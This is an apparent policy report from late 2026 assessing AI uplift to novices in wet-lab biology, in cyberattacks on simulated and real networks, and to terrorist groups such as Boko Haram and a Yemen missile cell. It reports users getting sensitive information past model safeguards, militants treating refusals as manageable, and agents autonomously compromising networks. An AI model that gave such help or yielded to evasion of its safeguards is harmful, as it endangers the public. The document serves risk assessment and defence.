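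For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the results to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. (A wet lab is one where people handle chemicals and living material.) The respondents were virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts were far off.

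| Who made the forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know this work best, but they underestimated its difficulty more than any other group, perhaps because they have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner. Sceptics often attribute this mistake to outsiders. The groups are small, so the ranking could partly be luck.

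Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Respondents put the chance at 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 per cent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only roughly double their estimate, which suggests that they see skill as one barrier among several.

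### Why the same novices look like experts on a computer

Before the Active Site trial, most studies of AI and biology tested what people could write down or work out at a desk. The early ones found little benefit from AI. OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which could have been due to chance (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans drawn up with and without AI. Both studies date from 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models.

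By 2025, AI was a large help with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

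The results of this study and the Active Site trial differ partly because the two measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Active Site's main measure required a person to get everything right on three lab tasks in a row. The models were much the same in both studies, so they do not explain the difference in results.

The novices also contributed less to the computer-based tasks than it appears. When Zhang and colleagues gave the problems directly to the models, the models often scored higher than the novices using them. Someone who only has to pass on a model's answer can seem to have gained an expert's ability without learning much. In a laboratory, though, a person has to notice that a sample looks wrong before they can ask about it.

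Two features of the study may inflate the result. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had "ample time", according to Zhang and colleagues. The study was also small. Ten people without scientific training answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Still, even the low end of the interval is a gain of more than two and a half times. In addition, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite safeguards meant to prevent it.

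Models also do well when tested on their own. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about laboratory problems. According to Chan and colleagues, virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1 per cent, and the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 57.4 per cent. Scores like these were a large part of why people expected the Active Site novices to do well.

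Hong and colleagues suggest that such scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Their data fit this. Forty per cent of the AI users never showed a model a picture of their work. Both the AI users and the group without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users lost confidence in AI, while the other group became surer that it would have helped them. But those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them least, so more practice with chatbots might not have been enough.

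A few smaller experiments have also put novices in a laboratory, though in one of them the group with AI did better. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task using harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

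The pilot is more useful for its observations. In early sessions, an AI model that could speak and see kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A later text-based model did not do this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people rather than on statistical significance, which they think small trials will rarely reach. They are right about trials of ten people, but policymakers also need to know how large the effect is, and a close account of ten people cannot settle that.

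### Was it the hands or the advice?

Many people read the Active Site result as support for the view that a lack of tacit knowledge still holds novices back.

Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks alone. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse might not require it. They also note that basic laboratory skill is not rare, since American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

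Unlike those students, Active Site's participants had no teachers, but some of the results still support Jia and colleagues. People were thought to need a mentor to learn to grow human cells, because the task depends on cleanliness and on recognizing whether the cells look healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Almost no one completed the other two core tasks. So participants did face a serious barrier, but not in the task that the usual account of tacit knowledge would suggest.

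*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, provides evidence about what that barrier was. The researchers re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one of the two difficult tasks. Before starting the bench work, participants had to work out which of the supplied materials to use and how to combine them, a step that can be done entirely on a computer.

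In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 AI users asked for materials, 56 of those asked for the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. Poor lab skills don't explain all 44 failures among those who asked for the right materials, because the notebooks showed that many people had asked for several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

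Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes, as well as a lack of manual skill, held the novices back. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often got this part wrong, but the reanalysis shows how many people it affected.

With a good plan, the other novices would probably have succeeded at a rate below 41 per cent, because the 29 who ended up with one despite poor advice may have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the rest would have failed in the lab anyway. Of the 29, 17 did fail there despite having the right materials and method, so practical skill still mattered. It is also doubtful that bad advice left the AI users worse off than they would have been without it, since by Hong and colleagues' count the internet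 group asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring, because bad advice is much easier to fix than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who asked for materials had received a correct plan and then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a generous upper estimate for one task, and more people would still have had to complete the other core tasks.

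The forecasters' median guess was that the AI group would have a 7 per cent success rate if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If the reanalysis is right about the advice, that guess could easily be too low.

However, an AI can get better at answering set questions without having good judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, tests something closer to the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues consider hard to acquire. Reilly and colleagues took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents usually interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had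 the relevant knowledge, but a novice is unlikely to know which hint to give. Reilly and colleagues graded the agents against what each laboratory decided, so some of the rejected answers may have been reasonable.

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. An essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, explains why such trials lag behind new models. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The essay proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. On that schedule, results from at least one more large trial should already be out.

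### Trained biologists

People who already know some biology may be the greater worry. Chan and colleagues expect users with university training to gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. They also start much closer to being able to do harm. There also seems to be no published trial comparing experienced scientists' lab work with and without AI. The evidence comes from written exercises, mostly reported in Anthropic's system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and safeguards.

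To test Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult but already published piece of virology. None of them had worked on weapons or biodefence. Twelve had the model, with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

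The biologists with the model wrote significantly better plans than the internet group, but their plans still contained 4.3 critical failures on average. The best plan contained two, and nobody produced a complete one. When Anthropic had the model do the task alone as an agent, its plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the trained biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do without them.

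The average number of critical failures is an imperfect measure of danger, because a single one is enough to make a plan fail. The average could drop for a long time without anyone becoming able to do the work, and then a small further improvement could matter a great deal. However, someone with a laboratory can test a plan, find out where it fails and correct it, which the exercise did not allow. Anthropic adds that writing even a perfect plan is far from being able to carry it out, since this work is hard for experts too.

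The numbers are also noisy. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model was probably no worse at biology. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. A difference of one failure is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two models, and this also applies to the improvement to 4.3.

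Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to explore worse scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The typical rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several found that the model helped most on subjects they knew least about. One of them suggested that this was because people have trouble spotting mistakes outside their own field.

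Later tests support that suspicion. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that experts had found errors of scale in the work of Claude Mythos 5.1, as well as guesses presented as confident figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Biologists' typical rating was again 2.

The same report describes a defensive exercise in which teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Five biologists took part, each paired with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but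 the exercise had very few teams and no group without AI to check that claim. If the result holds up, AI can help a capable biologist do passable work in a neighbouring specialism, which is what a group of two or three people would need to cover several sciences.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as though they can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judges that they cannot yet replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to create new ones. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help threat actors who already had substantial resources.

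These verdicts rest on limited evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that most of the support for them comes from people who found the model's judgement and ideas inadequate in exercises like these. Automated tests now count for less because models pass many of them. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a handful of experts working with a model that the company is about to release. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot rerun the exercises to check.

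Some of the strongest results come from specialised design tasks. Mythos Preview beat three-quarters of a group of 57 skilled people at designing genetic sequences for a set purpose, though not the best of them. Chan and colleagues list many similar achievements by AI systems built for biology, most of which are useful in medicine. They warn against treating each achievement as a step towards a weapon, because a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. They say no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

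### Laboratories run by AI

Robots could make the dispute about hands-on laboratory skill less important. If a machine does the physical work, success depends on the quality of the instructions rather than the novice's dexterity.

AI can already do some laboratory work. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, using each round's results to propose the next changes. In other work that Chan and colleagues describe, a model wrote the instructions for a robot that then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. A system called BioMARS, which combined AI agents with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand, the kind of task beginners were thought to need a mentor for.

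The most complete example so far is AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, stresses that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals.

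The scientists also didn't test whether AutoDNA could help a novice do anything they otherwise couldn't. All the experiments took place in a laboratory that experts had set up for the purpose. To get the same benefit, an attacker would have to build such a laboratory, which takes the skills that the machine is supposed to replace, or get access to someone else's. Getting access looks more plausible if automated laboratories start to take requests from outside customers, but the business running the laboratory would then see the request and could refuse it.

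A dangerous request might go unnoticed. AutoDNA tests its instructions in a simulation before carrying them out, which can catch mistakes such as starting a measurement before the sample is in the machine, but the simulation does not check what the experiment is for. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist who commented on the work, worried that a person could set up an experiment and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agreed that the laboratory would need extra protections, including a step that requires a human's permission. Turner wants future tests to cover everything a user can do with the whole system, including whether its checks would stop a prohibited experiment before it starts.

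## How much does AI help small groups carry out cyberattacks?

A cyberattack is carried out entirely on computers, from studying the target to copying the stolen files, and requires no laboratory, living material or manual skill. An AI agent that can use a command line can therefore, in principle, do most of the work. The agent also learns quickly whether a step worked, while someone growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake. If AI gives small groups new destructive abilities in any field, the first signs should appear in cyberattacks.

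By late 2026, the best models could take over a simulated company network in tests without human help, and British and American officials were describing a wave of real intrusions by people using AI agents. The known harm was mostly stolen data.

AI helps attackers with planning, speed and scale. Breaking into a company can take dozens of steps, and the right next step depends on the result of the last one. An AI agent can keep track of the steps and results for someone who couldn't do it alone, and it works faster than a person and without breaks. One person can also run many agents at once against many targets, which even excellent advice from a chatbot would not make possible.

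### Tests on simulated networks

Much of the controlled evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve something hidden. Its harder tests use a "cyber range", a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

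In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

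Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computer systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the industrial systems. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

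AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared the cap, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. Attackers could therefore improve their chances by spending more money, without learning anything about hacking.

AI models' cyber capabilities have outpaced AISI's estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend by a wide margin, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

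### A weaker model that anyone can run

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish its weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times. In a separate test of turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about half the cases.

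The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was better than earlier open-weight models at following a long attack through and recovering from failed approaches, but had no verified successes on a harder set of challenges.

Kimi K3 was clearly the weaker attacker, but the comparison understates how useful it is to criminals. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with no special access might well get more from a model that succeeds one time in ten than from a much better one that usually refuses.

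With a success rate of one in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The 32 steps must also be completed in sequence, so small improvements at each one multiply. If, as a simplification, every step is equally hard and independent of the others, a model that finishes 10 per cent of the time would pass each step about 93 per cent of the time, and one that finishes 65 per cent of the time would pass each step 98.7 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, a modest improvement in reliability at each step would close most of the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. The best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, had reached only step 11 on average.

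### How a range differs from a defended network

The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. The attack starts after someone has gained access to the network, and the designers built in a route for the attacker to find. No security staff are watching, and a model isn't penalized for doing something that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that it was unclear how it would do against a well-defended one.

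AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range imitates a firm that produces sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, again with their cyber safeguards off, and published the results on 1 December.

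| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules.

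OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so the success rate rose from zero to 100% within a few months. The rise was so abrupt partly because only complete attacks count, so GPT-5.6 Sol would score zero whether it came close or got nowhere. But the result also means that a range can stop being informative almost as soon as it is ready. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected this one to last much longer.

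Zero Energy is still easier than a well-run company network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that it has no cloud systems, no real users and no security team to watch and respond. It is also smaller than most business networks, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network, but it considers them a lower bound on what the models can do.

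The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day. According to KBY Technologies, the agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards, though defenders would probably be able to detect the attack.

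Unlike the biology trials, these tests had no novices and no control group, so they do not measure uplift. But when an agent completes the whole attack by itself, the skill of the person who started it matters much less. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study often did worse than the models alone, but someone who only has to name a target and wait has fewer chances to hinder the model. A real attacker would still need to obtain a capable model, find a way into the network and turn the stolen data into money, none of which the ranges test.

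### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. Organisations in several sectors had described incidents in which attackers used software that lets a model run much of an intrusion. Security professionals originally designed such software to test networks with the owner's permission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed its popularity with attackers to its wide availability, combined with cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access to closed ones.

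The FBI had issued a similar alert about one of these programs earlier that month, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Various groups had been using the program since at least August against banks, hospitals, manufacturers, governments and others. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers seeking money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, a breach involving a cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of the organisations connected to the service.

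The alert also says that researchers had found over 1,600 installations of the program exposed on the internet by early November. That is good evidence that the program is popular, but it is not a count of attacks, because some installations probably belong to researchers or professional testers, and one attacker may run several.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI.) Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted, and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure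 Security Agency said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal information between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from about ten in September. Reports were already rising before October, with 1,264 from April to September, slightly more than the 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so the true totals may be higher.

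### How much of this was AI, and who was behind it?

Nobody has published a count of how many of the Japanese breaches involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Xinhua's account of the regulator's data does not mention AI. The timing fits the British and American warnings, but another possible explanation, raised in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), is that a single breach at a supplier can expose data belonging to many of its clients. Publicity may also have prompted companies to look for breaches they would otherwise have missed. AI is a plausible explanation for the fivefold jump in the daily rate within a month, but its role in Japan is still only suspected.

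The evidence is better in the cases that the FBI and the NCSC describe, because particular software leaves traces that investigators can recognise. Even so, investigators are likely to miss some uses of AI and overestimate others. The NCSC says the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so an attacker who asks a model for advice and then works carefully by hand may never appear in its figures. Hackers were also automating attacks long before capable AI models existed, so a fast, repetitive attack is not necessarily the work of an AI agent. Developers can check directly for misuse of their closed models, but not of open-weight models, which the NCSC names as one of the main factors behind the current wave.

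AI-assisted attacks can increase without attacks increasing overall, because criminals who already broke into companies every week may have switched to AI tools. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), British officials said at the start of November that software companies were finding and fixing flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. The "marked rise" that the NCSC announced three weeks later was in attacks using AI, so it doesn't establish how much the total has grown. The Japanese evidence does show a growing total, but doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

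The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used the program it described in November. Attacks by state-sponsored groups provide little evidence about what groups without state support can do. The theft from the South Korean institutions is the clearest criminal case, because the FBI says the motive was financial. Attackers reportedly used the same program to break into systems at the European Commission in October, but a report that identifies the program does not identify who used it.

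This also limits what we can conclude from the FBI's most worrying statement, that the program lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. The FBI is describing what the software makes possible. To show that novices are doing this, investigators would have to find the attackers and learn how much they knew beforehand. The autumn's attackers could be beginners, or experienced criminals who now get more done.

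### Does it matter if attacks only become faster and cheaper?

The NCSC has avoided describing AI as a source of new kinds of attack. In November it said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

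Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, sees these facts as a cause for concern. He warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a scale that used to be unimaginable. In his view, many organisations have got away with poor security for years, and AI is making that much harder.

Horne's argument is convincing because attackers' limited time has been protecting many of their potential victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small firm works one time in ten and brings in $5,000 when it does, an average of $500 per attempt. If each attempt takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the firm is safe however bad its security is, because attacking it would lose money. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $100, attacking any similar firm becomes profitable, and thousands of organisations that weren't worth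 attacking before become targets without any change in the attack itself.

Speed can make a similar difference. Checking the alarms each morning may adequately protect a company against an intruder who needs a week, but one who needs three hours can finish before the next check.

The NCSC's remark that the tools offer nothing new to a typical attacker is compatible with the FBI's concern about people with little expertise, because an ability that professional criminals have had for years can still be new to a beginner. Proliferation is this spread of existing abilities to more people. AI could increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks and, perhaps even more, the number of attempts each one makes.

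Even when break-ins are cheaper, a thief with data from a thousand companies still has to sell it or persuade the victims to pay, and then collect the money without getting caught. Those tasks may limit how much criminals gain from automation, even if agents can help with some of them. Companies can also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, so a target that is profitable one month may not be the next.

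The assessment that AI adds nothing new may not last either. It covers attacks in the autumn of 2026, many of which used cheap models well behind the best. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research to get into a network with no planted weakness. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI's finding that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months. If the NCSC is right, criminals will be able to use models that do more than exploit forgotten faults, without a developer's permission.

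### Has anything so far been catastrophic?

None of these attacks comes close to the worldwide devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis. The accounts describe stolen data and unauthorised access but no deaths. The largest figure, about 260 million people affected by breaches in Japan since April, is roughly twice the country's population because it counts people again each time their data leaks. Such breaches can lead to fraud and cause distress, but even a very large number of them does not amount to the collapse of a society.

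The term "critical infrastructure" can make the attacks sound worse than the evidence shows. The FBI's warning covers several infrastructure sectors, including government, but stealing an electricity company's records is very different from cutting off the electricity. Skinner notes that widespread technology outages had disrupted American services a few weeks earlier, and that officials blamed most of them on technical faults rather than attacks.

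Officials expect more serious attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports on an open letter in which more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals, among others, could soon be at risk. AI companies build the models that cause concern and also sell models for defence, so they have a commercial interest in this message. But the Cooling Tower result gives some independent support to the worry about infrastructure, because a model has completed a simulated attack of that kind, although on an undefended range.

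To become a catastrophe, a cyberattack would probably have to disable essential services for a long time or hit a great many organisations at once. The attempted sign-ins at 2,250 organisations after a single breach suggest that shared suppliers make the second possibility more realistic. Most criminals have no reason to want this, because they need their victims to stay in business and pay. But that restraint depends on the attacker knowing who the victims are. Someone who sets hundreds of agents to work on whatever they can get into, rather than picking targets one at a time, may not find out that one of the targets was a hospital until its systems have stopped working.

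## What have terrorists and militants done with AI so far?

Terrorists and militants have mostly used AI for advice on things they were already doing, such as planning raids, repairing weapons, building bombs and making propaganda. Public evidence shows that at least one large armed group routinely uses chatbots and trains its members to use them, but it does not show that any attack succeeded only because of AI.

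Each kind of evidence is incomplete. Former fighters can describe what happened inside a group, but only from memory. AI companies can see what people typed into their products, but often don't know who typed it. Police and prosecutors know who their suspect is, but may learn about the AI only after an arrest. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman, quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), complains that nobody has a secure way to combine this evidence.

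### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account from inside an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge. In summer 2025 and early 2026, she interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in Nigeria. The conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. She says they talked to her because she had worked on the case for almost a decade, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

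Her interviewees said both main factions had set up AI units of five to 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked a chatbot and sent the answer back down. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

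Between 2023 and 2025, according to Juelich's interviewees, foreign operatives trained the faction aligned with the Islamic State to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Members of the rival faction said they had learned from other jihadist contacts. Kempkey and colleagues had found that fighters carried only ordinary human know-how from one war to the next. If the interviewees are right, AI skills now spread by the same routes.

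The former members said they consulted AI before, during and after operations to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, adjust tactics and understand why an attack had gone badly. One said the group had sent 200 fighters into a battle and lost 60, and had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. Another told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Some were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group used AI only for conventional operations.

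These accounts are good evidence that Boko Haram used AI regularly, because people from rival factions, with different trainers, described similar arrangements. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helped. All 27 people had left the group, and ASIS International notes that most of the use they described dates from 2024, when models were far less capable.

Fighters may also be wrong about why they did better. In Active Site's biology trial, only the participants without AI grew more confident in its help. Armed groups were also gaining other new tools in the same years. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* cites a 115-fold rise in recorded drone strikes between 2018 and 2025. A commander who has just lost 60 men might also decide to send fewer next time without any advice from AI.

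HSToday points out that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International nevertheless describes the findings as uplift, meaning better results without many more resources, which is a looser standard than the one used in the laboratory trials. Juelich also argues that several improvements together enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have allowed. Interviews can't establish that, because they can't show what Boko Haram would have achieved in the same war without AI.

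The units may matter more than any one answer from a chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* offers a comparison with the Islamic State's vehicle bombs, which got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many skilled engineers had died. A unit with shared accounts and several trained users loses less when one member is killed, although somebody still needs the manual skill to build what the AI describes.

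The chatbots refused some requests, but the former members considered refusals manageable. AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. We can't check that claim from the interviews, but Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

### Missile software in Yemen

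A group in Yemen seems to have tried something more ambitious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) recounts one of the cases, in which "a cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen" had three weapons programmes, for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and another missile with several planned versions, one of them hypersonic. The cell used Claude to develop guidance and control software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers.

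Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The users did test a guided rocket, but it failed. Anthropic knows this because the users later asked Claude why, according to El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*. Anthropic then blocked the accounts it had identified.

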